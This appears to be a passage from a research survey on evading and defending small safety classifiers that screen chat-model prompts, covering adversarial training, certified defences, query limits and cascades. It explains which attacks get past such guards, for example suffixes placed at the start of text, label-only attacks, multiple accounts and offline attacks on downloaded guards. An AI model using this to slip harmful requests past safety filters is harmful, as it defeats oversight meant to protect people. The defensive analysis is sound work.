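The adversarial training experiments so far used models of roughly BERT's size or smaller, so they can't show whether the weakness depends on model size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this with classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They made the classifiers from Pythia, a family of language models that share a design and training data but differ in size, and repeated many of the tests on Qwen2.5, a newer family.

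The classifiers had six tasks. Two were spotting spam and judging film reviews. In two others, the classifiers compared a pair of conversations with a chatbot and chose either the more helpful or the more harmless one. The two artificial tasks were checking whether two passwords matched and deciding which of two words was longer.

The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged text. The simplest tried random ten-token strings until one worked. GCG, a white-box attack, used gradients to improve its ten tokens step by step. BEAST built a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The added strings were mostly gibberish, such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" at the end of one work email.

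Before adversarial training, larger models were often harder to fool, but not reliably. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. These mixed results fit those of BERT-Attack, in which a larger BERT was about as easy to fool as a smaller one. Howe and colleagues mention a study by Yang and colleagues in which larger models were somewhat more resistant to word swaps.

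A model's size is therefore a weak predictor of how easily someone can evade it. An operator who replaces a small classifier with one ten times the size might gain robustness, but would have to test the new model to find out.

### Five rounds of training

Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they ran the attack on 200 texts against the current classifier and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on a mix of 1,000 ordinary and attacked texts, and made the attack stronger for the next round. Repeating the attack each round keeps the attacked texts up to date with the classifier, as the min-max objective requires.

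On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training, when the pool held only 1,000 attacked texts. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. These were new attacks on the trained classifier, so the result avoids the weakness of tests that use old attacked texts.

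Whether the protection carried over to other attacks depended on how different they were.

| Training attack | Test attack | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end | GCG with twice as many steps | Protected | Protected |
| GCG, at the end | BEAST, at the end | Protected | Protected |
| Random tokens, at the end | GCG, at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% | Less benefit |
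| GCG, at the end | GCG, 90% of the way through the text | Slow improvement, sometimes none | Mostly protected |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the start | No reliable protection | No reliable protection |

BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG, so it is not surprising that training on GCG also worked against it. The results for position are more worrying. Putting the tokens at the start of the text, with the same attack and the same number of tokens, was enough to get past the training at every model size. The classifiers had apparently learned to disregard strange text at the end, and only the larger ones also disregarded it a little earlier in the text. Howe and colleagues ran the test with tokens at the start only once per model because it took a lot of compute, so its details are less certain.

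The difficulty of the task also mattered. When the tokens moved to 90% of the way through the text, a Qwen classifier with 0.5 billion parameters kept its protection on spam detection but not on judging harmlessness. Judging harmlessness is closer to safety screening, but the classifiers were right only 59% to 71% of the time on that task even without an attack.

Howe and colleagues also tried to detect the gibberish with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. BEAST raised a text's maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples, because the ordinary texts already contained very unlikely passages. Any threshold would have missed many attacks or flagged many innocent texts.

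### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues also compared the cost of attack and defence. For each Pythia model, they calculated how much computing power GCG needed to succeed on 2% of texts, and how this changed as the defender spent more on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

attack cost ∝ (training cost)^*s*,

with *s* below 1 at every size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would succeed more often than before.

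This describes how each side's computing needs grow, not which side needs more. The defender trains the model once to protect every message, while the attacker has to run the attack again for each new text. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the computing power of the model's original training succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used ten times as much as the attack, or a thousandth of one per cent of the original training, cut the success rate to under 10%. Attacking ten messages therefore takes as much computing power as the whole defence.

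But both amounts are tiny for a small model. For a Pythia classifier with 124 million parameters, a millionth of the original training computation is about 2 × 10^14 calculations, which a data-centre graphics card can do in a few seconds, so the computation needed would not by itself stop an evader who had downloaded the classifier.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They didn't observe this at any size they tested, and it wouldn't help an operator who chose a small classifier to save money.

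### What this means for a small classifier

One advantage of small classifiers is that they take little compute to train. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest Pythia models 60 rounds and the largest only 5. The operator of a small classifier can run many rounds and repeat them whenever a new attack appears.

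A small classifier copes less well with attacks it wasn't trained on, so the operator needs to train it on a wider range of attacks, with text added at the start and in the middle as well as at the end. Howe and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and they tested only decoders (Pythia and Qwen), not encoders. The position of the added text may affect BERT differently, because BERT classifies from the first token, while a classifier built on a decoder usually uses the last.

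We also shouldn't expect the same fall from 90% to 20% against synonym swaps. An appended string leaves all the original evidence in place, so the classifier only has to learn to ignore the string, which looks out of place, whereas a synonym swap replaces some of the evidence with an ordinary word. Yoo and Qi's BERT trained on thousands of attacked film reviews, many more than the 1,000 texts in Howe and colleagues' first five rounds, but TextFooler still fooled it on two out of three reviews.

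Retraining may still help against an evader who prepares edits on a public copy of the classifier and has few chances to test them on the real one. In Mein and colleagues' experiment, most of TextFooler's finished edits failed against a fresh BERT trained only on ordinary reviews. An operator who trains a downloaded guard further on their own data might get some of the same benefit. However, the effect was much weaker on sentence pairs, and an evader could respond by pushing the edits further past the public copy's threshold.

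## What certified defences guarantee, and for which edits

A classifier that withstands every attack its developers tried may still fail against the next one. A certified defence deals with this by proving that no edit within a stated set can change the classifier's answer on a given text. If *S*(*X*) is the set of allowed edits of a text *X*, the proof shows that

*F*(*X*′) = *F*(*X*) for every *X*′ in *S*(*X*).

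Even a short text has far too many edited versions to try them all, so the proof needs a shortcut.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed edit changes the label. No attack that uses only allowed edits can push accuracy on the test texts below this level. Accuracy under the strongest such attack may be higher, because the proof can fail on a text even when no allowed edit would change its label.

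### Putting all the synonyms in a box

Interval bound propagation calculates limits on the classifier's score that hold for all the allowed synonyms at once. Jia et al. and Huang et al. applied it to word swaps in 2019. The defender lists the allowed synonyms of each word, then finds the smallest and largest values in each dimension of their vectors. These ranges form a box that contains all the synonyms' vectors.

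Suppose each vector had two numbers, and "good" was (0.8, 0.2), "fine" was (0.6, 0.4) and "decent" was (0.5, 0.3). The box would run from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first number and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. If the classifier's score were twice the first number minus the second, the lowest score in the box would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. If scores above 0 meant "favourable", no swap among these words could change the label.

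The method calculates a new box after each layer of the network. When a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights *W* and adds *b*, a box with centre *c* and half-widths *r* becomes a box with centre *Wc* + *b* and half-widths |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is the same table without the minus signs. This takes little computation, however many combinations of synonyms there are.

The limits are too cautious. In the example, the lower limit is 0.6, but the lowest score of any real word is 0.7, for "decent". The 0.6 comes from a corner of the box, (0.5, 0.4), that matches no word. Extra layers make this worse because a box lets each number vary independently. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, and one unit outputs *x* while another outputs −*x*, their sum is always 0, but the boxes allow any sum from −1 to 1.

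Defenders can keep the boxes small by training the network on the worst score in each box, but this makes the network less accurate on ordinary text. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) found that such training lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and an LSTM's accuracy at sorting questions into ten topics from 74.7% to 54.3%.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the task. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) measured certified accuracies of 79.7% and 78.7% for the two 2019 methods on film reviews, but only 14.0% and 12.4% on Amazon reviews with five possible labels. If the five labels were equally common, a classifier that gave every review the same label would have a certified accuracy of 20%, because no edit could change its answer.

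BERT is harder to certify for two reasons. It has twelve layers in which the vectors of different words affect one another, so the boxes can grow too large to prove anything. Its tokeniser also splits some words, such as "communicates", into pieces. A synonym may have a different number of pieces, in which case no single box fits each position. Later researchers replaced boxes with more flexible shapes and applied them to models with BERT's general design, but *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) notes that these methods still limit the number and size of a model's layers.

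### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with a model of any size. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and takes a vote. The voting defences of Hauser and colleagues and of Wang, Xiong and He work similarly but lack a proof of robustness. Smoothing adds a calculation of how far an edit could shift the vote.

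The simplest version hides words. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy with a mask token. Suppose a review has 20 words, each copy keeps 4 of them, and an attacker changes 2. The chance that a copy hides both changed words is

C(18, 4) ÷ C(20, 4) = 3,060 ÷ 4,845 = 0.63,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With both changes hidden, the copy is identical to one made from the original review, so the classifier must give the same answer. Only the other 37% of copies can vote differently. If 90% of the original copies voted "favourable", at least 53% still will, and the label is certain to survive.

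With three changed words, the chance that a copy hides all of them falls to 0.49. The "favourable" share of votes could then drop to 39%, so there is no certificate. The attack might still fail, because the calculation assumes that every copy containing a changed word switches its vote to the wrong label.

In practice, the defender has to estimate the share from a sample. If 90 of 100 copies are classified as "favourable", the true share could plausibly be as low as 82%. Subtracting 37 points leaves 45%, which is too low for the two-word certificate. With 4,000 copies, the lower limit is about 89%, which is enough. Smoothing therefore needs thousands of copies, and its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, usually between 95% and 99.9%.

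Keeping fewer words gives a stronger guarantee, because each copy is then less likely to contain a changed word. If each copy kept only 2 of the 20 words, a 90% vote would certify four changes. But the vote would seldom reach 90%, because the classifier would have to judge each copy from two words. When RanMASK hid 95% of the words in film reviews, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as random guessing.

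### Synonym tables

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, swaps words instead of hiding them. In each copy, it replaces every word with a random member of a set of up to 100 related words. The proof depends on how much the sets of two synonyms overlap. If "good" and "fine" have 98 of their 100 words in common, changing one to the other can shift the vote by at most 2 percentage points. For several changed words with overlaps *q*_1 to *q*_R, the limit is

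1 − *q*_1 × *q*_2 × … × *q*_R.

Ten changes with an overlap of 0.98 could shift the vote by 18 points. At that rate, a long review in which any word might change could never get a certificate, yet SAFER certifies many of them because of how it builds the sets. It follows chains of synonyms, and if a chain has fewer than 100 words, they all get the same set. The overlap is then 1, so swapping one of these words for another has no effect on the vote. For such words, SAFER works much like the shared codes of *Robust Encodings*.

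The sets must be large enough to certify most predictions but small enough to preserve the information the classifier needs. With at most 20 words per set, a convolutional network labelled 88.5% of film reviews correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 65.6%. With a limit of 100, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With a limit of 1,000, accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%, because the classifier lost too much information.

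SAFER also works on BERT, where it reached a certified accuracy of 87.4%. An ordinary BERT in the same study had 91% accuracy before an attack and 20.1% under TextFooler. But SAFER's guarantee covers only swaps in its own synonym table, and TextFooler normally takes its candidates from a different list.

### Insertions and deletions

RanMASK covers any replacement word, including a misspelling, but it assumes that the text keeps its length. Inserting one word at the start moves every later word to a new position, so the certificate no longer applies. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by making copies of the text with random words deleted and the gaps closed. A copy that loses the inserted word could also come from the original text.

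Their certificate covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced words. Each word disappears from a copy with probability *p*. If μ_1 is a lower limit on the winning label's vote share and μ_2 an upper limit on the runner-up's, the number of edits that the certificate covers is

log_p[(2 + μ_2 − μ_1) ÷ 2], rounded down.

For *p* = 0.9 and vote shares of 95% and 5%, this gives five edits. Even a unanimous vote gives only log_p(0.5), or six edits, so the deletion rate limits the guarantee for every text, however obvious its label. The next table lists this limit alongside Huang and colleagues' results for RoBERTa. Without smoothing, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.5% on film reviews and 98.0% on the spam task.

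| Words deleted | Most edits possible | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: median edits covered | Spam: accuracy | Spam: median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 85.6% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 68.0% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |

The emails and the reviews both average about 230 words, so length doesn't explain the difference. Signs of spam probably appear throughout an email, while a review's label can depend on one word. A classifier that gives "worth seeing" and "hardly worth seeing" the same label is robust to the insertion of "hardly", but it gets one of the two phrases wrong. A guarantee against arbitrary edits is therefore desirable only for edits too small to change the correct label. In some short requests to a chat model, a one-word edit is probably enough to change it.

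Zhang and colleagues say their method, Text-CRS, covers synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. It uses a different kind of randomness for each, such as shuffled positions for reordering and small random changes to the word vectors for insertion. Its best certified accuracies averaged 90.2% across the four kinds of edit, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Text-CRS measures an insertion partly by how far it moves the words. Inserting a word at the front of a 20-word text moves 19 words by one place each and an empty slot by 19 places, for a total of 38. Text-CRS can certify a total of at most 20 for a text of this length. Huang and colleagues prove that for any text longer than two words, Text-CRS can't guarantee safety against even one insertion or deletion at an arbitrary position, though it may still cover some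 insertions near the end.

The next table compares the main methods on long film reviews.

| Method and classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Edits covered | Random copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network | 81.7% | 79.7% | Any number of swaps from a synonym table | None |
| SAFER, convolutional network | 88.1% | 81.2% | Any number of swaps from a synonym table | 5,000 |
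| SAFER, BERT | | 87.4% | Any number of swaps from a synonym table | 5,000 |
| Text-CRS, BERT | | 89.6% | Synonym swaps, with a limit that varies by text | 100,100 |
| RanMASK, RoBERTa | 86.9% | | Any replacement words; median of 2 | 5,000 |
| CERT-ED, RoBERTa | 88.3% | | Replacements, insertions and deletions; median of 2 | 5,000 |

The certified accuracies aren't directly comparable. SAFER's figure counts only reviews whose label stays the same even if every listed word changes, while Zhang and colleagues don't say how large an edit their 89.6% covers. The two figures for interval bounds come from separate studies.

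Smoothing also helped against attacks its certificates didn't cover. TextFooler reduced an ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews to 8%, while the CERT-ED version still scored 54%. On spam, the ordinary model scored 36% and the CERT-ED version 95%. The attacks on the CERT-ED version were generated against it directly, with access to its confidence scores.

However, Huang and colleagues counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure. TextFooler averaged 12 seconds per film review against the ordinary classifier and 173 against CERT-ED. Some of CERT-ED's apparent protection may therefore come from slowing the attack, which wouldn't stop an evader who had downloaded the system and could leave the attack running.

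### Two methods from 2026

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to a large language model used as a classifier. The model first shortens the text to its most important words. CluCERT then makes copies with random synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group. On news topics, its certificates covered an average of 3.5 changed words, against 2.8 for RanMASK. It was 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill in hidden words.

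CluCERT's proof has several weak points. The certificate applies to the shortened text, but one edit to the original could change which words the model keeps. The masking argument also requires that a hidden word have no effect on the copies, but CluCERT replaces it with a synonym. If an attacker changes "good" to "dull", the copies may contain synonyms of "dull".

Wang and colleagues also multiply the possible shift in the vote by an estimated factor, which makes it smaller. The estimate assumes that copies containing the attacker's chosen words are no more likely than others to vote for the correct label. But an attacker would choose the most telling words, and copies that keep those words probably vote correctly more often. The certified numbers are therefore better treated as estimates.

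S-GBT is closer to interval bounds. Bouri and Saoud's earlier method limits how strongly each output responds to each input, and S-GBT also limits how quickly that response can change. If an edit changes the *j*th input number by δ_j, then the change in a score is at most

Σ_j *M*_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k *T*_jk|δ_j||δ_k|,

where *M*_j is an upper limit on the score's slope anywhere in the allowed region, and *T*_jk is an upper limit on how fast that slope can change. But if *M*_j already holds everywhere in the region, the first sum is enough by itself. The second can only make the guarantee weaker, so any benefit has to come from its effect on training.

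Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic. This is actually the network's accuracy under one attack, measured on 1,000 questions it had already labelled correctly. The network's accuracy without an attack was 63.3%, so it would get about 57% of all questions right under that attack.

The earlier method's figure of 67.3% looks like a share of all questions, because the comparison methods all score lower under attack than on ordinary text, while S-GBT scores much higher. If so, the new method did worse. The tests also covered only convolutional networks and LSTMs, so they provide little evidence about current encoders.

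### A certificate for a safety filter

Erase-and-check is a certified defence for safety screening. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* and tested it with Llama 2 and with DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) as the filter. Its simplest form protects against text added to the end of a prompt. It checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, removing up to *d* tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

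The proof takes one step. Suppose the filter flags an unsafe prompt *P*, and an evader adds up to *d* tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly *P*, so the system still blocks the longer prompt. The guarantee involves no voting or statistical uncertainty, and it covers the error an evader wants, which is an unsafe prompt passing as safe. The certified detection rate equals the filter's ordinary detection rate on unsafe prompts.

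For up to 20 added tokens, the method needs 21 checks, which a small classifier can easily afford. It can also protect against a block of text at any position, but the number of checks then rises quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Added text | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 166,751 |

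More checks also mean more false alarms, because a single flag is enough to block a prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real rate should be lower because the versions are so similar. Some errors are predictable, though, because shortening a harmless prompt can make it look alarming, as when "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill". Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues therefore included shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

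The guarantee covers only added text, because deleting tokens can't restore the original prompt if an evader has replaced or misspelled a word. The filter may still catch the edited prompt, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Edits outside the guarantee

Each method leaves out edits that worked in earlier attacks. SAFER and interval bounds cover any number of word swaps, but only from a fixed table. The table excludes misspellings and many of the replacements a language model could generate. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" token to every word's synonyms to cover words outside the table, but they call this a naive solution and didn't test it.

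CERT-ED and RanMASK don't depend on a list, but they certify only a few edits. The median certificate for film reviews covers two edits, whereas BERT-Attack changed about nine words per review. On unreliable news, the median was six edits for articles averaging 270 words. Some effective attacks make far more edits, such as removing all the spaces from a text, as Gröndahl and colleagues did, which changes nearly every word.

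Random deletion works especially poorly on short messages. If each word is deleted with probability 0.9, then 39% of the copies of a nine-word message are blank. If the classifier labels blank text "safe", an unsafe message of this length can get at most 61% of the votes for "unsafe", which is enough to certify only one edit. With a deletion rate of 95%, 63% of the copies are blank, and the message passes as safe without any editing.

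The news results are consistent with this. The stories in CERT-ED's test averaged 38 words, so at a deletion rate of 99%, about two-thirds of the copies would be blank. Accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance for four topics.

None of these methods can certify a classifier against paraphrases. Turning "The food was wonderful and I'd happily go back" into "I can't wait to return, because every dish was superb" takes ten word edits, and the original has only nine words. A certificate that allowed any ten word edits to a nine-word sentence would also cover every other nine-word sentence, so the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

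A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is correct. If a classifier wrongly passes an unsafe message, smoothing may certify that it will also pass similar ones.

### The cost of a certificate

Certification with 5,000 copies took Huang and colleagues an average of 3.3 seconds per film review on one data-centre graphics card. RanMASK took 13.3 seconds, partly because its copies keep their full length. Both are far slower than the tenth-of-a-second target for the production guard in *Persona Guardrail*. The copies are independent, so an operator could reduce the delay by spreading them over more cards, but the total computation would stay the same.

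That much computation cancels the main advantage of a small classifier. At a deletion rate of 90%, 5,000 copies contain about as much text as 500 copies of the original. The 12-billion-parameter guard that Jeon and colleagues tested is 80 times the size of their encoder, so running it once on each message would probably take less computation than certifying the encoder's answer.

An operator who wants extra resistance but doesn't need a proof could use far fewer copies. In the attack tests, CERT-ED's vote used only 100 copies, which together contain about ten times as much text as the original message. Adversarial training adds no computation per message once the classifier is in use.

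## How much evasion matters once a small classifier is in use

To evade the filter of a live chat service, an attacker has to find an edit that changes the classifier's answer before the operator blocks them. They also have to get the edited message past any other guard and still receive a useful answer from the protected model. The operator's difficulty is that nearly all messages are harmless, so even a low false positive rate affects many innocent people.

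### How good small encoders have become

Three comparisons from 2026 show how well small encoders do on ordinary tests. Each used different test texts, so the F1 scores are comparable only within a row.

| Small encoder | F1 | Larger guard | F1 | Speed or cost of the encoder | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, 395 million parameters (Na) | 0.83 | GuardReasoner, 1.24 billion | 0.82 | About 100 times less computation | Wrong labels in the training data |
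| GLiNER Guard Omni, 209 million (Minko and colleagues) | 0.77 | YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 0.86 | A 147-million version handled 194 requests a second on one graphics card | Mostly left to future work |
| Ettin, 150 million (Jeon and colleagues) | 0.55 | Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.39 | 245 texts a second, against 1.3 | Four prompting techniques |

LeanGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the same 127,465 examples, but GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning didn't make it more accurate. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to GuardReasoner's scores clustering near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to separate the worst texts from the rest.

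But LeanGuard still missed 55% of harmful texts at that threshold, even though nobody had edited them to fool it, so an evader facing such a filter may not need an attack. Na tested robustness to wrong training labels, not to edited messages. With 30% of the labels wrong, LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, which is reassuring for an operator with messy data.

GLiNER Guard Omni scored slightly higher on average than Llama Guard 3 8B, but clearly lower than the best large guards. It was weakest at judging chat models' responses in many languages, where it scored 0.59 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.79.

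Jeon and colleagues also tested an Ettin encoder with 400 million parameters. It missed 15% of harmful responses, while the smaller Ettin missed 42% and Llama Guard 4 missed 66%. Most of the difference between the two Ettin encoders comes from where their thresholds were set, rather than from their size. The larger one flagged 13.4% of all responses, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one, but the two were about equal on a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on the threshold (0.929 for the larger and 0.939 for the smaller, where 1 is perfect).

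All these miss rates are uncertain because the test labels describe the prompts, and nobody labelled the individual answers. A classifier that correctly passed a polite refusal could be marked as a miss. The four prompting techniques, which included spreading a request over several turns, are also quite different from misspellings and word swaps.

### Hidden scores and limited attempts

Early attacks often needed hundreds of queries per text and could see the classifier's score for each query. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, tested attacks with fewer queries or no scores. These are their results for BERT on short film reviews.

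| Queries allowed | TextFooler, with scores | Label-only attacks | Words changed by label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14% to 31% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% | 12% to 27% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 12% to 24% |

A limit on queries hurts TextFooler, which uses many of them to rank words. Label-only attacks did better with less information because they start from a badly damaged text that already fools the classifier and use their remaining queries to repair it. Ten volunteers gave the original label to only 63% to 70% of the texts these attacks made with 100 queries. Counting only that share as successes reduces the success rate to about 59% to 66%, which is still no lower than TextFooler's rate with access to scores.

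Hiding the scores therefore protects a classifier less than one would expect from tests that simply withheld them from TextFooler. It may not help with long texts either. With 400 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded on 87% of film reviews averaging 215 words, whereas the label-only attack of Chen and colleagues mostly failed on long texts. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a service that allows several hundred queries shouldn't rely on hidden scores.

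Limiting attempts is probably more effective. *TextHacker* (2022) notes that a service can deny access to someone who sends too many queries in a short time. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, suggest temporarily blocking runs of suspiciously similar queries, because the more successful attacks they tested needed many queries. One attack that needed only about two queries per text succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. All their success rates are multiples of 10%, so the samples may have been very small. For biological misuse, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes combining automated detection with human reviewers, who can suspend accounts.

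The value of a limit is easy to calculate if attempts are independent. When each edited version has a probability *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, an evader has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If the operator blocks the account after three flags, the evader has to succeed within the first three tries, and the chance falls to 14%.

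Even a low miss rate gives limited protection without such a block. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, a monitor OpenAI introduced with o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, but that figure doesn't account for users who reword a blocked prompt and try again. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of getting through, a user who tried 50 times would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

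Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the evader's chance of success. If the 5% comes from a few requests that always pass and many that never do, the chance stays at 5% no matter how many times the evader retries. The typo tests of Bassani and Sanchez fall somewhere between that case and independence. But an evader can also learn from each refusal and choose a better edit next time, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

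An evader can also get round the limit by using several accounts. Seven accounts with three tries each allow 21 attempts, which brings the chance back up to 66%. A downloaded copy of the classifier is a bigger problem because it has no limit at all. If an operator uses a public model such as LeanGuard unchanged, the evader can do all the searching offline and then needs only one attempt on the live service.

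Retraining the model restores some of the protection, but perhaps not enough. The lowest transfer rate that Becker and colleagues found with their imitation detectors was 21%. Even at that rate, an evader with three independent tries would succeed at least once about half the time, compared with 14% for an evader working blind.

### The edited text still has to work

An edited prompt that passes the classifier is useless to the evader if the protected model refuses or misunderstands it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) followed the same prompts from the guard to the final answer. Its guard, built on the large language model GPT-4.1-mini, compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, blocks close matches, and then checks the rest against descriptions of known jailbreak methods.

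The researchers had another language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer closely resembled any of the known ones.

| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the comparison with known prompts | | 16.1% |
| Passed the whole input check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Made the protected model misbehave | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Rewording made the prompts less successful overall. Of the prompts that passed the input check, about 71% of the originals went on to work, but only 42% of the reworded ones did (20 out of 48). Chang and colleagues suggest that removing the prompts' resemblance to known jailbreaks may also have removed some of what made them effective. Measuring only the first step would have given a success rate of 16.1%, more than ten times the final rate.

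The comparison with the originals slightly understates what an evader could achieve, because an evader could send the original prompt first and the reworded one only if that failed. Trying both would succeed between 4.9% and 6.3% of the time. The rewording also aimed only to get past the comparison with known prompts. An evader who also adjusted it to pass the second check, and kept only versions that got useful answers, would presumably do better.

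These percentages won't apply directly to a small classifier. GuardrailAgent's input check takes almost seven seconds per prompt and, unlike an encoder, relies on stored examples. The protected model, ChatGLM3-6B, also has weak safety training. A stronger model might refuse more of the prompts that got through, but it might also interpret damaged text better.

Anthropic measured how much a disguise can harm the answers of its chat model Claude Opus 4 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The model answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly when asked normally. Under two heavy disguises, of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers, it got 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first disguise removed most of the model's usefulness. The second did much less damage, and Cunningham and colleagues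 expect that evaders could find disguises that do even less.

Chat models usually understand ordinary typos, so adding them probably does little to worsen the answer an evader gets. The laboratory figures are likely to overstate the danger most for heavy disguises, because these change the text enough to confuse the chat model as well as the classifier.

### The price of a stricter threshold

An operator worried about evasion could lower the threshold so that the classifier flags more messages. The rarer harmful messages are, the larger the share of these extra flags that will be false alarms.

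Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 3%. The classifier now catches 50 more harmful messages, but it also flags 19,980 more harmless ones, about 400 for each additional harmful message caught. The share of flags that are correct falls to 3%.

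Figures for actual guards give similar results. In tests by Chang and colleagues, Meta's small encoder Prompt Guard caught 53.5% of jailbreak prompts and flagged 0.6% of harmless ones. With the same mix of messages as in the example, about 8% of its flags would be right. Llama Guard 4 caught 67.6% of the jailbreak prompts and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would make about 40% of its flags right. The 40% estimate is shaky because it rests on one flagged prompt out of 1,000 harmless ones. A chatbot wrote those harmless prompts, so they may also be easier to recognise than real messages.

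False alarms also make it hard to block people after three flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, someone who sends 300 of them has a 58% chance of getting at least three flags. The operator would have to count only flags that come close together, or only those on similar messages, and a patient evader could then spread out their attempts. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the chance of three flags in 300 messages is only about 1 in 2,000, which makes a strict block much more practical. A small classifier is unlikely to reach that rate by itself without missing most of the harmful messages.

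### Passing doubtful cases to a larger guard

In a cascade, a small classifier reads everything and passes only doubtful cases to a larger guard. The main advantage is that a false alarm in the first stage uses some computation but doesn't block anyone, so the operator can set a much lower threshold than would be tolerable if the small classifier made the final decision.

The table continues the example of a million messages, with invented error rates. In the cascade, the small classifier sends 98% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones to the larger guard, which flags 95% of the harmful messages it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

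| | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Messages the larger guard reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, normal threshold | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0 |
| Small classifier, low threshold | 980 | 99,900 | 1% | 0 |
| Cascade | 931 | 500 | 65% | 100,880 |

The cascade catches more harmful messages than the small classifier does at its normal threshold and raises a twentieth as many false alarms. The larger guard processes only a tenth of the traffic.

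*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a general formula for the share of flags that are right:

ΩΛ_1Λ_2 ÷ (1 + ΩΛ_1Λ_2).

Ω is the ratio of harmful to harmless messages, and each Λ is a stage's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. In the example, Ω is 1 ÷ 999, Λ_1 is 0.98 ÷ 0.10 = 9.8 and Λ_2 is 0.95 ÷ 0.005 = 190, which gives 65%.

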